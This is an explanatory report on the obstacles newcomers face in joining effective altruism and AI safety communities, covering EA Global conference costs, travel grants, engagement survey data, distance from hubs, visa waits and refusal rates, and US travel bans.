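# Barriers for newcomers to AI safety and effective altruism communities

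## How newcomers enter effective altruism and AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. Some work on problems such as global poverty, farm animal welfare, pandemics and artificial intelligence, while some just give part of their income to charities that others have researched. AI safety is research, policy and support work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. People do this work in AI companies, universities, governments and small non-profits.

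The two communities overlap because many people in EA regard AI as one of the most pressing problems. *EA Survey* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) reported that in 2022 people in the movement rated global poverty and AI risk highest among causes, with biosecurity close behind. Still, a person can spend a whole career in AI safety without accepting EA views about giving or which causes matter most, and many people are active in EA for years without working on AI.

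A newcomer is someone who wants to take part but has no established place, reputation or contacts. Much of what newcomers encounter comes from one organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the main conferences, an online forum and online courses, and supports local groups. CEA's chief executive and chief of staff, Zach and Oscar, put its core staff at 66 at the end of 2025 and its operating costs for that year at $21.8 million. Staff memories in *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) show that its events team includes a programme lead for AI events.

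### The route, step by step

CEA sorts the people who use its programmes into tiers of engagement, and *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts for 2024 and 2025. The tiers are the clearest published outline of how someone moves from curiosity to a job, although they leave out the AI safety courses and fellowships that other organisations run.

People usually first hear about effective altruism or AI safety from a friend, a podcast, a book or a careers website. These sources introduce the basic ideas and some places to look next, and require almost nothing of the newcomer. CEA counts people as "exploring" if, for instance, they view three pages of its main website, click a link in its newsletter or log in to its forum. It counted about 58,000 such people in 2025, up from 47,000 the year before.

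Newcomers next take an introductory course or join a local group. In 2025, 769 people finished one of CEA's online courses, and roughly 900 more finished an introductory programme at a group that CEA supports. Many groups call these reading and discussion courses "introductory fellowships", which is confusing because a fellowship is usually a fixed-term training or research programme, and those come later. This step mostly takes time, and it gives newcomers knowledge, a facilitator and some peers who can comment on half-formed plans.

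The third step is a conference, where the newcomer meets people who already do the work and where organisers start to select who can take part. For its main conference series, EA Global (EAG), the Centre for Effective Altruism asks whether applicants have taken, or intend to take, "significant actions" informed by EA ideas. Its examples include choosing a field of study, applying for relevant jobs, writing a thesis on a relevant topic and volunteering a lot of time. Someone who has only finished a course may therefore have little to put on the form.

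The next step is a fellowship or an independent project. A fellowship usually comes with a mentor, and it is where a newcomer starts to build a reputation, because strangers can now judge their work and the mentor can vouch for it. Selectors want some evidence of ability beforehand, which a course certificate probably doesn't provide. A first grant or job then requires a record like the one a fellowship provides, and it helps a great deal if someone at the funder or employer already knows the applicant.

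In *10 Years of EA Global*, several CEA staff describe going from conference attendee to employee. Angelina Li volunteered at the 2017 conference in Boston, where CEA's events director noted Li as a good volunteer. Five years later, the director got in touch about a job. Robert Harling went to EAG London in 2019 with a student group, felt anxious and mostly stuck with friends. Harling later worked full-time for a local EA group and in 2024 got an email invitation to apply to lead EAG. These accounts cover only people for whom the route worked, and their employer published them to mark an anniversary, so they can't show how often it works. They do show that a contact can lead to a job years later.

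In 2025, CEA's tiers narrowed from about 58,000 people exploring to 10,000 actively involved, 4,900 "committing to impact" (mostly EAG attendees) and 2,700 in jobs that CEA classes as high-impact. These figures can't be read as pass rates, because the first three are snapshots of one calendar year and anyone in a higher tier also counts in the lower ones. The largest group in the lowest tier is the 40,208 visitors who looked at three or more web pages. For the job figure, CEA instead checks public LinkedIn data for people who used its programmes in the previous three years. Li and colleagues say they are not claiming that CEA's programmes caused these careers.

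Some people start with a job in the field and meet the community later, if at all. Experienced policy officials and machine learning engineers, for example, may go straight to an employer. About 30% of the growth in the job tier came from professionals who already held such a job when they first engaged with CEA.

### The events, and why people go to them

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs or supports four kinds of event. The descriptions below come from its *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, and the attendance counts come from Li and colleagues.

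| Event | Who runs it | Format | Main audience | Individual attendees, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global (EAG) | CEA | Two to three days, international | People who know the core ideas and are acting on them | 2,943 |
| EAGx | Local organisers with CEA support | Two to three days, regional | People who know the core ideas and want to learn what to do with them | 3,238 |
| EA Summit | Local organisers with CEA support | One day, local or national | Mostly people new to EA | 1,095 |
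| Virtual conference | CEA | Online | Anyone who can join remotely, including newcomers | 2,630 |

The EAGx figure includes a few similar events under other names. The virtual conference, formerly EAGxVirtual, is now called EA Connect, and CEA's own team took it on in 2025. An organiser's reply under *Save the date EA Connect 2025* (2025) describes a very similar format to the earlier conference, with talks, workshops, networking and mentoring.

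The Summits are the newest format and the one most aimed at newcomers. CEA tried three in 2024, and *Celebrating 10 years of EAGx* (Keßeler and the EAGx team, 2026) describes plans for at least 22 in 2026, alongside ten EAGx conferences. *Announcing a new CEA supported local event series*, the post that introduced the Summits, explains that EAG and EAGx exist mainly to help people who already know EA progress faster. CEA sees some recruitment of less engaged people at these larger conferences but doesn't design them around it.

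All of these events have talks, but EAG and EAGx are mainly for one-to-one meetings. Attendees find each other's profiles in the event app, Swapcard, and agree on a time and place to meet, usually for about 25 minutes. CEA posts many of the talks on YouTube, so people who stay home miss little of that content, but they do miss the chance to discuss their own plans with someone who knows the field. Kuhan and AW write in *Doing 1 on 1s better* that a main reason to fill a conference with meetings is to get personal feedback on the questions an attendee most needs answered.

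Harling (2025), in *A reflection on EA Global London*, thought it likely that the 1,596 people at that year's conference held more than 10,000 one-on-one meetings over a weekend, or around 12 or 13 each. *Numerical Breakdown of 47 1-on-1s as an EAG First-Timer* describes a newcomer who had 47 meetings at an EA Global conference and felt like one of the most junior people there.

The organisers select attendees because the usefulness of a meeting depends on who is in it. CEA credits much of the conferences' value to an application process that raises the quality of the meetings. It puts less emphasis on meetings at Summits, because two newcomers who talk to each other are less likely to make a useful connection and may confirm each other's misconceptions.

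One-on-one meetings depend on strangers' goodwill and can also go wrong. *Avoiding some 1:1 Pitfalls at EA Global/x*, by a member of CEA's community health team, collects complaints from two years of feedback forms, including unanswered requests, a mentor who looked at a phone throughout, and advice that felt like pressure. The author stresses that such meetings are a small minority. But they hurt newcomers more than established attendees, because someone who has not yet had many good conversations may take one rude meeting as the whole movement's judgment of them.

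### Ten years of EA Global in figures

CEA has run 24 EA Global conferences since 2015. According to *10 Years of EA Global*, the conferences since 2018 have had more than 18,000 attendees in five cities and online, with an average satisfaction rating of 8.6 out of 10. Attendees reported over 155,000 "meaningful connections", or between eight and nine each. They rated the conference as five to six times more valuable than the best alternative use of their time, with some estimates as high as 15 times.

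The connections figure is probably an estimate rather than a count of actual pairs of people. In *The best EA Global yet?*, a report on 2021, CEA said it multiplied the average number of new connections that people reported by total attendance. It defined a connection as "someone you feel comfortable reaching out to to ask for a favor". That is a reasonably demanding standard, but the multiplication assumes that people who skip the feedback form made as many connections as people who fill it in. In London in 2025, 523 of the 1,596 attendees answered the question about recommending the event, so its record score of 9.07 out of 10 excludes about two-thirds of attendees. If unhappy or indifferent attendees are less likely to answer, all of these figures are somewhat too high.

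More important for newcomers, all of these ratings come from people who applied, got in and attended, in person or online. A score of 8.6 is decent evidence that attendees like the conferences, but it doesn't measure what rejected applicants would have gained, or whether people who couldn't come would have gained more than those who did. The "five to six times more valuable" figure relies on attendees' guesses about the weekend they would otherwise have had, with no comparison group to check them against.

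### How people say they got involved

The broadest evidence on entry comes from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. The 2024 edition had 2,078 respondents. Participation is voluntary, and *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with EA or engaged with the community "however loosely". Because the movement's true make-up is unknown, nobody can check how well the sample matches it. Rethink Priorities suspects that it misses less engaged people. The survey also can't reach people who tried to get in, failed and left, so it is poorly suited to measuring barriers directly.

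Among respondents, 17.9% said they first heard of EA from a personal contact and 15.8% from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Another 12.7% named a book, article or blog post, and about 8% named a local or university group. Rethink Priorities also sorted 1,196 written answers by whether EA outreach had played a part. In 31.2% of them, someone had actively promoted EA, for example through an advertisement or a group. In 24%, the person had come across material made by people in EA. The remaining 44.8% involved no outreach, such as when a friend mentioned the idea in conversation.

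In a separate question, respondents could select multiple factors that had been important for getting involved. The most common answers were 80,000 Hours (59.2%), personal contact with people in EA (45%), the charity evaluator GiveWell (34.2%) and EA groups (30.6%). The 18.5% of respondents who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours raise its share, but it still ranks first without them, at 53.2%.

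The answers differ by how involved people are now. Among highly engaged respondents, 60.9% credited personal contact, compared with 26.5% of the less engaged. For EAG, the figures were 24.9% and 3.3%. Meeting people may well turn mild interest into commitment, but the survey can't establish this, because keen people also seek out more meetings. Part of the EAG gap also comes from the survey's engagement scale, which gives attending an EAG as an example of considerable engagement.

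Respondents who did not identify as White were more likely than White respondents to credit 80,000 Hours (65% against 58.4%), the EA Forum (25.4% against 16.1%) and CEA's online courses (12% against 5.8%). One plausible reading is that open, online routes matter most to people who don't already have a friend in the movement. The results for women fit this reading less neatly, because women relied more often than men did on both personal contacts (52.2% against 43.3%) and the online courses.

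Personal contacts still matter after people join. Asked what had most helped them have an impact over the past year, survey respondents again chose personal contact most often (42.3%). EAG and EAGx together were the most common source of a valuable new connection (31.6%). Yet 54.5% of the less engaged respondents had made no such connection through any of the listed channels, compared with 12.6% of the highly engaged.

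### What counts as a barrier

A barrier here means something that stops or discourages a newcomer who wants to take part, for a reason unrelated to what the organisers are trying to select for. A researcher who wins a place at EAG London but can't get a visa has met a barrier. The term doesn't cover deliberate selection, such as CEA turning down an applicant who has not yet done anything with EA ideas. CEA says it picks the applicants who seem most able to help each other, though one can dispute that rule or how well CEA applies it. The term also excludes lack of interest, as when someone reads three web pages and decides that the community is not for them.

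In practice, selection rules and barriers are often hard to tell apart. A selection rule can deter people who would pass it. According to *Announcing a new CEA supported local event series*, CEA's data indicate that some engaged people it would like to see at its conferences never attend, possibly because the application process makes the conferences look exclusive. A rule can also reward things that require money or free time. Long hours of volunteering count in an EAG application, and a student with a paid evening job has less time to volunteer than an equally committed student without one.

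Lack of interest is also easy to misjudge from outside. Of the three pilot Summits in 2024, those in Brazil and Nigeria drew strong attendance, while the one in South Africa drew less interest than CEA expected. Low turnout could mean that few people there cared about the ideas, that few had heard of the event, or that the date or venue was unsuitable. Someone has to ask the people who stayed away, because the attendance count would be the same in each case.

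## What attending a conference costs and who pays

Money is the easiest barrier to measure, but people often confuse what CEA spends per attendee to run an EA Global conference with what the attendee spends to go. Attendees' costs are a ticket, travel, accommodation, perhaps a visa, and any pay lost on the days away. Donors cover most of CEA's costs but usually little of the attendees'. The two are connected because travel support comes out of the same event budget as the venue and catering.

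### What CEA spends

In *How much do EAGs cost (and why)?*, the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) put the cost of each EAG in 2022 and 2023 at about $2 million to $3.6 million, or $1,500 to $2,500 a head. San Francisco in 2022 was the most expensive. These are direct costs before ticket income, and staff salaries, software and office space would add about 25%. For London in 2023, CEA published the whole budget:

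| Item | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Catering | £739,680 | 38% |
| Venue | £532,918 | 27% |
| Audiovisual and recording | £170,976 | 9% |
| Travel grants | £110,000 | 6% |
| Printing and signs | £106,658 | 5% |
| Production company | £98,810 | 5% |
| Furniture hire | £33,611 | 2% |
| Other | £161,317 | 8% |
| **Total** | **£1,953,970** | |

Catering is effectively part of the venue cost, because large venues recover some of the rent through food prices. Few venues in any city can hold 1,500 people, and most of these require organisers to use the venue's caterer and meet a minimum spend. For Boston in 2023 the minimum was $540,000, with prices such as $55 for lunch and $8 for a cup of tea. CEA guesses that customers choose a venue by its rent and only later discover what the meals cost. Commenters suggested using university buildings, and one knew of a yearly event at Harvard with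 over 1,000 attendees and far lower costs, but that event paid the university's internal rate because a Harvard group helped organise it.

According to *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA Events Team*, the average gross cost per attendee fell from about $2,000 in 2023 to about $1,600 in 2024. CEA dropped the Saturday and Sunday dinners, removed a stage in Boston and took over production work it used to outsource. It saved more than $260,000 on food and drink in Boston without changing venue. In London, it cut venue and catering costs from $1.7 million to $800,000 for a conference only slightly smaller than the previous year's.

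The net cost, after subtracting what attendees pay, fell further, from about $1,900 to $1,300. Roughly $400 of that drop came from cheaper events and $200 from attendees paying more. *A reflection on EA Global London* reports a net cost of around $850 per attendee at EAG London 2025. With 1,596 attendees, that comes to about $1.36 million. Li and colleagues found lower costs per attendee at all three EAGs that year. A regional conference can be cheaper still. EAGxAmsterdam cost €387 per attendee in December 2025, according to Herbert's *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*.

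The savings don't seem to have made people like the conferences less, since satisfaction scores rose in both years. But some of the cost has moved to attendees, who now buy more of their own dinners.

The size of the subsidy can put people off. CEA has heard that some people it wants at EAG don't apply because they doubt they would gain enough to justify what CEA would spend on them. CEA answers that if it admits someone, it has already judged the expense worthwhile. It also points out that one more attendee can cost less than the average, since many costs are fixed.

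### What the attendee pays

The default ticket cost £200 in 2022, and students got in free. In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) planned to charge about $500 for a place that it hoped would cost it $1,000 to provide. CEA's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?* gives the default price as $500 (£400). Students and people looking for work can request a free ticket on the application form, and others can get a reduced price. Attendees paid an average of about $235 each in 2024, so many people evidently pay well under the default.

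When CEA announced the increase, one commenter worried that $500 would make EA more insular, because people who have never been to an EAG tend to underestimate what they would get from it. The commenter suggested a discount for first-timers. Another replied that first-timers could get about the same value for much less money at an EAGx. That is a fair answer for people with an EAGx nearby.

For people who live far away, the ticket is a smaller problem than the cost of travel and accommodation. This example compares someone who lives in London with someone who flies in from Nairobi for EAG London, which the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA) *EA Global* listing dates to 29–31 May 2026. The ticket is CEA's default price. The hotel rate of $150 a night is a commenter's guess under the CEA cost post, and London may well cost more. The fares, visa fee and incomes are round-number assumptions,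 with monthly take-home pay of $4,000 in London and $500 in Nairobi. The Nairobi figure assumes a graduate in formal work, and many people there earn less.

| | Londoner | Visitor from Nairobi |
|---|---|---|
| Default ticket | $500 | $500 |
| Transport | $30 | $850 |
| Accommodation, three nights | $0 | $450 |
| Visa fee | $0 | $175 |
| Lost pay (one day; three days) | $190 | $70 |
| **Total** | **$720** | **$2,045** |
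| **Share of one month's pay** | **18%** | **409%** |

Attending costs the visitor from Nairobi almost three times as much in dollars as it costs the Londoner, and more than twenty times as much relative to income. This conclusion depends little on the exact fare or salary. Someone in Nairobi who earns $1,000 a month would still need about two months' pay. People with paid leave can subtract the lost pay from these totals, but they use up holiday instead.

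A free ticket cuts the Londoner's bill by more than two-thirds, to $220, but the visitor's by only a quarter, to $1,545. If CEA also pays for transport and accommodation, the visitor still has to cover $245, or about half a month's pay. Ticket discounts therefore mostly help people who live near the conference, while travel support matters a lot for everyone else.

### How travel support works

*Travel and Accommodation Support*, from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), sets out the rules as of January 2026. CEA intends this funding for people who earn less than $50,000 a year and could not otherwise attend. It makes exceptions for people who earn more but are short of money for another reason, such as dependants or very precarious work. CEA asks applicants to try their employer or university first, and then to request only what they need.

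The $50,000 guideline is fairly loose. A junior employee in New York and the graduate in Nairobi can both fall under it, although the trip would take a far larger share of the graduate's income. CEA therefore has to do much of the selection by judging who couldn't come without help.

CEA reviews requests for travel support as they arrive and has a limited fund, so applying early helps. It warns applicants not to make plans that assume they will get the money. Reviewers decide whether to admit an applicant before they can see any request for support, so asking for money shouldn't hurt anyone's chances of getting in.

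This separation protects individual applicants, but a tight travel budget can still affect who gets a place. In 2023, the organisers of EAGxNYC heavily favoured local applicants, partly to spend less on travel grants. EAG doesn't currently prioritise applicants by location.

Support for attending EAG covers transport and accommodation. Some regional conferences give more detailed limits, which apply only to their own events. EAGxCDMX, held in Mexico City in 2026, paid for economy travel and normally two nights' accommodation. It capped grants at $250 for people from elsewhere in Mexico and $800 for people from the far south of South America, and decided on applicants from outside the region case by case. The grant didn't cover the ticket, though attendees could request a free one, and it generally didn't cover travel insurance. The organisers paid visa fees only in exceptional cases. EAGxBerkeley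 (2024) capped grants at $400 and described its funds as "extremely limited". Neither policy mentions lost pay.

### Where the system fails people

The advice not to count on travel support is honest, but hard to follow for someone who can't attend without it. In *EA Global London 2025*, the discussion thread for that conference, an applicant asks whether to apply for a visa before hearing about travel support. The applicant needs to start the visa process at once, but can't travel unless CEA pays for the flights and accommodation. They could lose the visa fee if they apply now and don't get support, but the visa may come too late if they wait.

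A student in Canada describes a milder version of the problem in *Where to find EAG funding support*. EAG Bay Area had admitted the student, who budgeted under $1,500 for flights from Toronto and accommodation but couldn't comfortably spend that much. After reading CEA's warning, the student was looking for another funder. Two people's posts can't show how common the problem is, but they do show that it also occurs outside LMICs.

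Late decisions on applications also make the trip more expensive. A commenter on CEA's announcement of its spending cuts reported that several Australians had applied about 90 days before EAG London or San Francisco in 2022 and heard back only 30 to 40 days before the event. By then fares had risen, and some of them had little time left to arrange leave. Another commenter looked up flights from London to San Francisco and found fares of £400 to £500 two months ahead, but sometimes £1,500 or more at short notice. CEA could absorb that difference when it funded nearly everyone, but people who pay their own way may have to drop out.

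CEA has partly fixed this. Since 2023, one successful application has been valid for all EAGs in the same year, and most applicants now hear back within ten working days. People who are admitted early can book early, but only if they can pay for themselves. Those who need funding must also wait for a funding decision, and in 2026 they had to submit a separate request form for each event.

EAGxCDMX and EAGxBerkeley can both pay attendees in advance, and attendees then return whatever they don't spend. Otherwise, attendees pay for the trip themselves and submit their receipts for reimbursement within two weeks after the event. The visitor from Nairobi would then have to pay $1,300 up front, which is more than two and a half months' pay. An advance would avoid this, but not every attendee is guaranteed one.

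EAGxCDMX may still reimburse people who have to cancel and can't get a refund. This matters most to people who need a visa, since they could be refused one after buying their flight.

### From funding nearly everyone to funding a few

The rules were much more generous in 2022. In *Apply to attend an EA conference!*, the Centre for Effective Altruism urged people to apply even if they couldn't afford to come, because "we can most likely fund you". In practice it funded travel to any EA conference for people who had been admitted and needed the money.

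The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and EA suddenly lost one of its largest sources of money. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had supported EA and given to it through a charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund. According to the forum post *CEA serious incident report*, CNBC reported on 30 November that CEA had filed a report with the charity regulator for England and Wales over the collapse. Charities file such reports for reputational damage as well as lost money, so the filing doesn't establish that CEA itself lost funds.

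Around the end of the year, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced in its *Update on spending for CEA-run events* that it would cut spending. It cited FTX first, then a fall in the money available to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA work, and the growing number of other projects that funders could support. CEA said it would probably have to be "much more conservative" about how much travel money it gave and to whom. It would also cut back on catering, and people with higher incomes might pay more for tickets.

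The savings took time to appear because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had booked the venues for its first two conferences of 2023 before the collapse. CEA reports that its total spending rose from $6.9 million in 2021 to $25.1 million in 2023, and it made most of its cuts in 2024. Its groups team also used to pay for local groups to travel to EAG and EAGx, but *Group Support Funding* now lists these grants among the things CEA can't cover.

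The situation has improved slightly since then. CEA planned to support more attendees with travel grants in 2025. Attendees also used about 98% of the support that CEA approved for EAG London 2025, up from about 70–75% in the past. If the approved total stays the same, that increase pays for roughly a third more travel. CEA says it had been trying to direct support to people who couldn't attend without it. The high rate could also come from choosing people who are certain to travel, which would disadvantage applicants who still need a visa, but there is no evidence that CEA did this.

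IvanB's *Applications are now open for EA Global 2026!* offers "limited support" to people who couldn't attend without it. The announcement gives no budget or approval rate, so newcomers can't use it to estimate their chances of receiving support.

### Are travel grants a good use of charitable money?

The main argument for the grants is that attendees help each other, so one person's presence is worth more than that person would pay for it. Eli Nathan, who wrote CEA's 2023 post on conference costs, gave an invented example in which a conference might be worth $500 to an attendee and $1,000 once the benefit to others is included. Nathan added that the people who gain most from advice and new contacts are often students or out of work. If CEA charged everyone the full price, it would lose many of the people who could gain the most from attending.

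One person who lived very far from London nearly didn't apply to EAG in 2022, but went with travel support and came home feeling part of EA and much more confident about trying things and contacting people. CEA's follow-up surveys include more concrete results. For example, one attendee met the research manager of an AI safety fellowship, applied and became a fellow there. But only about 5–10% of attendees answer these surveys, and CEA chose which stories to publish. It also doesn't say which of these attendees had travel grants, so the stories are weak evidence about the grants in particular.

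The main argument against travel grants is that a charity that pays $1,300 for someone's flight and hotel can't spend that money on a local event, a course or bed nets. The $1,300 is about one and a half times the average net cost of a place at EAG London 2025, and it comes on top of whatever it costs to host the extra attendee.

A commenter on the cost post wrote that $2,000, about the cost of one person attending an EAG, could hire a pub in central London for an evening with 100 guests. Each guest would cost 1% as much as an EAG attendee, and the commenter was willing to bet that they would get more than 1% of the benefit. At that price per guest, the cost of one Nairobi trip would cover an evening for 65 people.

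Another commenter replied that the number of connections grows with the square of attendance, so an event's value falls much faster than its attendance. That seems wrong for one-on-one meetings because, as a third commenter pointed out, each attendee has the same number of meeting slots in a weekend however many people come. CEA staff argued more convincingly that experts will travel to speak to hundreds of people but not to a roomful. A newcomer in a city where nobody works in the field needs to meet a few people who can give informed advice or offer a job, and 65 local beginners can't replace them.

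Travel grants are harder to justify when in-person conferences are compared with online ones. Nathan said that virtual conferences produce around half as many connections per person but cost far less, and that CEA might run only virtual conferences if all it wanted was connections per dollar. It still runs conferences in person because it thinks they are much more likely to cause big career changes. Nathan called this an intuition and said that CEA had no measure of career changes per dollar. It mostly tracked connections, attendance and how valuable people found the event.

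Money spent on attendees' comfort could also go to grants. The attendee utilistrutil thought one EAG was extravagant and complained in *utilistrutil's Shortform* about the wine and the piles of leftover sweaters. Others defended the catering because shared meals keep people in the building and talking to each other. One guessed that a $30 dinner was worth about twenty extra minutes of EAG, or $90 an hour. That is only slightly better than the $100 an hour for the whole conference, assuming it costs $2,000 per person and gives each attendee 20 useful hours. Still, the $260,000 that CEA saved on food and drink in Boston would pay for 200 trips like the one from Nairobi, and at least some of those visitors would probably add more to the conference than the dinners did.

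Some people questioned whether CEA needed to cut spending. One commenter argued that Open Philanthropy still had enough money to fund its long-term causes for at least a decade, so the movement should decide by comparing EAG with future opportunities rather than by reacting to one bad year. Another replied that the loss of FTX's money was more than a temporary shortage, and that smaller budgets were probably right after it if the earlier ones had been.

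Another suggestion was to keep travel funding for people in LMICs and cut it for people in rich countries. There is a good case for this, since the same grant removes a much larger obstacle for someone on $500 a month. But it would shut out some people in rich countries who have little money, like the student in Toronto, and the same fund would cover fewer grants because long flights are more expensive. CEA could learn more about this trade-off by comparing what applicants who narrowly got travel funding and those who narrowly missed it are doing a year or two later.

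## Distance, visas and borders

CEA holds all of its in-person EA Global conferences in the US and the UK, so long flights and border controls are mostly a problem for people who live elsewhere. A travel grant can pay for their flight, but it can't make the trip shorter or get them into the country.

### Where people and conferences are

The best figures on where people in effective altruism live come from the EA Survey. The geography report of *EA Survey 2024*, by Elsey and Moss, found that 34.4% of respondents lived in the US, 13.5% in the UK, 32% elsewhere in Europe and 20% in the rest of the world. Low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), which hold more than three-quarters of the world's population, made up about 7% of the sample, or roughly 145 of 2,078 respondents. About half of that group came from Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

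Most respondents live outside the major hubs, the few places with a large share of the field's people, offices and jobs. London has 6.7% of respondents, the San Francisco Bay Area 5.7%, Washington DC 3.8% and New York 3.3%.

The main conferences are much more geographically concentrated than the community. IvanB announced 2026 EAGs in San Francisco in February, London in May and the US East Coast in the autumn, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) then chose New York for the third. About 16% of survey respondents live in one of those three places. Just under half live in the US or the UK, and everyone else has to cross a border to attend any EAG. For 2027, CEA's *Upcoming conferences* lists San Francisco and London, and Solar (2026), in *David Solar's Quick takes*, writes that CEA hopes to add a third on the US East Coast.

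Most Europeans can visit both countries with an online travel authorisation instead of a visa. Visas therefore probably affect a fairly small share of survey respondents, namely most of the 7% and people who live in a rich country on a poorer country's passport. But people who can't reach the events have fewer chances to become involved, and so less reason to fill in the survey. The 7% may partly be a result of the barrier, though it surely also matters that most EA writing is in English.

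### What people near a hub get

A newcomer can meet people at a conference for one weekend, while someone who lives in London or the Bay Area can meet the same people all year.

Newcomers get introductions more easily where they can meet researchers in person. A researcher who enjoys a conversation with a newcomer after a talk can arrange for them to meet a colleague that week. The researcher could also introduce someone in Nairobi by email, but would have to know that person first.

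Shared offices help people who already have a project. A newcomer with a desk in a building shared by several small organisations can ask a specialist to read two pages over lunch, and can learn which ideas others have tried and dropped. After three months of these conversations, the specialist can judge the newcomer's work far better than someone who met them for 25 minutes at EA Global.

People in a hub also tend to hear about openings sooner. A team may discuss a new job weeks before advertising it, and may never advertise a short contract. Someone far away can check job boards every day and still miss the early discussions and the unadvertised contracts.

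Nobody seems to have measured how many jobs come through these contacts, so this account relies mostly on how small professional fields generally work. The survey results are consistent with it. In Oxford, 72% of respondents put themselves in the top category of engagement, compared with 51% in Washington DC, 49% in London and 24% in the US as a whole. But committed people also move to Oxford because their employer is there, and 34.1% of UK respondents originally came from another country. Elsey and Moss also found that few respondents in London and the Bay Area belong to a local EA group. Perhaps people there get the same contact without one, although Elsey and Moss also suggest that older communities have more long-standing members who have stopped going to groups.

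Moving to a hub means paying high rent and, for most foreigners, getting a work visa. Newcomers who can't move must rely on short visits for much of their contact with the community, and visitor visa requirements can prevent even those.

### How a visa stops someone who already has a place

People who need a US visitor visa (B-1/B-2) to attend EAG New York can get a visa letter from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) only after it has admitted them. CEA doesn't advise on visa applications, but people who need a visa can ask for a faster admission decision than the usual ten working days. The letter doesn't guarantee a visa. AEJMC, an association of journalism educators, warns attendees of its 2026 conference that such a letter only confirms their registration and intention to attend.

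The applicant then needs an interview at a US consulate. On 17 August 2026, the next available visitor-visa interview in Mumbai was 14 months away, according to State Department waiting times published by BAL (2026), a US immigration law firm. CEA accepted applications for EAG New York until 27 September (Centre for Effective Altruism, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*). That was 19 days before the conference, far too late for someone in Mumbai who still needed an interview.

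Applying early doesn't always solve this. Someone in Mumbai who booked the next available visa interview in mid-August 2026 would get a date in October 2027, seven months after the next EAG in San Francisco. As of May, CEA had not opened applications for that conference. Some applicants get earlier interviews because consulates regularly release extra slots. Where the wait is shorter, CEA's rule that one approval covers all of a year's EAGs also helps. A person in Mexico City who was accepted before the February 2026 conference had about eight months to arrange a visa for the New York conference.

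In 2022 an applicant wrote on the EA Forum that the earliest available US tourist-visa appointment was in 2024. They had also applied for a UK visa to attend EAGxOxford when the faster paid service was unavailable, and a friend of theirs had waited six weeks for a UK visa. They suggested that CEA let people with weaker passports apply earlier. A CEA organiser replied that EAG applications would open much earlier for this reason, but that this wouldn't solve the problem for the US. The organiser added that CEA also saw many visa refusals and was trying to strengthen applicants' visa cases.

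Late applicants to EA Global London still have little time to get a visa. Applications for the 2026 conference closed on 10 May, and applicants could expect an answer by 13 May, 16 days before the event, according to Swiss EA community's *EAG London 2026*. Anyone facing a six-week wait for a visa would have needed to apply for it by mid-April.

Visa applicants must also show that they can pay for the trip. SBNS, a society of British neurosurgeons, tells foreign delegates to its conference to collect evidence of their employment and their ability to meet the costs. Many of the newcomers who most need a conference are students or people between jobs, who will find this hard. Those who rely on travel support from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) can't show that it will pay until it approves their request. CEA told one applicant in 2025 that it aims to process these requests within ten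 working days and can't refund any costs if it turns them down. If the decisions on admission and support come one after the other, they can take four weeks, all before the applicant applies for a visa.

The fees are a smaller obstacle, but still a serious one for people on low incomes. Boston University's *Visa Integrity Fee* (2026) gives the US application fee as $185, which applicants lose if the consulate refuses them. It also reports that by May 2026 some consulates had begun to charge another $250 when they issue a visa. Together the fees come to $435, or 87% of a month's pay for the Nairobi graduate on $500 a month. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *State Department Pilot Program Introduces $750 Fee* (2026) describes an optional $750 fee for an interview within ten business days. In August BAL listed this service only for posts in Mexico, Canada, Colombia and Central America,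 so applicants in Mumbai could not use it.

The consulate can still refuse an applicant after all this. The State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate* gives the share of visitor-visa applicants the department turned down in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. The wait times in the table are BAL's figures for August 2026.

| Nationality | Refusal rate | Next visitor-visa interview |
|---|---|---|
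| Mexico | 21% | 4 months (Mexico City) |
| India | 22% | 14 months (Mumbai), 9 months (New Delhi) |
| Philippines | 31% | Under half a month (Manila) |
| Colombia | 33% | 9 months (Bogotá) |
| Ethiopia | 54% | 3 months (Addis Ababa) |
| Nigeria | 57% | No figure (Abuja) |
| Kenya | 68% | No figure |

Waiting is the main visa obstacle for Indians, whereas most Kenyan applicants are refused. If Kenyans with a place at EAG New York got visas at the national rate, about 32 of every 100 would be able to go, and the other 68 would each lose $185. The real figure could be higher or lower because the national rates also include tourists and people visiting relatives. A conference guest with a steady job may do better than average, while a recent graduate without one may do worse. The rates are also a poor guide for countries whose citizens rarely need a visa. Canada's is 53%, presumably because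 only unusual cases apply.

Someone who is refused a visa can usually apply again. ESCRS's *Visa and Electronic Travel Authorisation (ETA)*, written for delegates to an eye surgeons' congress in London, advises people refused a UK visa to address every reason given in the refusal notice when they reapply. Someone accepted to EAG London in the last round of decisions would have had 16 days for both applications.

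### US entry rules and international conferences

The US also restricts entry by nationality. The Congressional Research Service's *Expanded "Travel Ban" to Take Effect January 1, 2026* (2025) describes a proclamation that restricts entry by nationals of 39 countries, up from 19 under an earlier one. NAFSA, an association of international educators, lists Nigeria, Senegal, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe among the countries under a partial ban in *Statutory Bases for Travel Bans and Restrictions*. The partial ban generally covers visitor visas. The travel ban was still in effect on 1 September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*.

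Nigeria hosted one of CEA's well-attended pilot Summits in 2024. In 2026, Nigerians, including those who had done well at the Summit, needed to qualify for an exception to get a visa for two of the year's three EA Global conferences.

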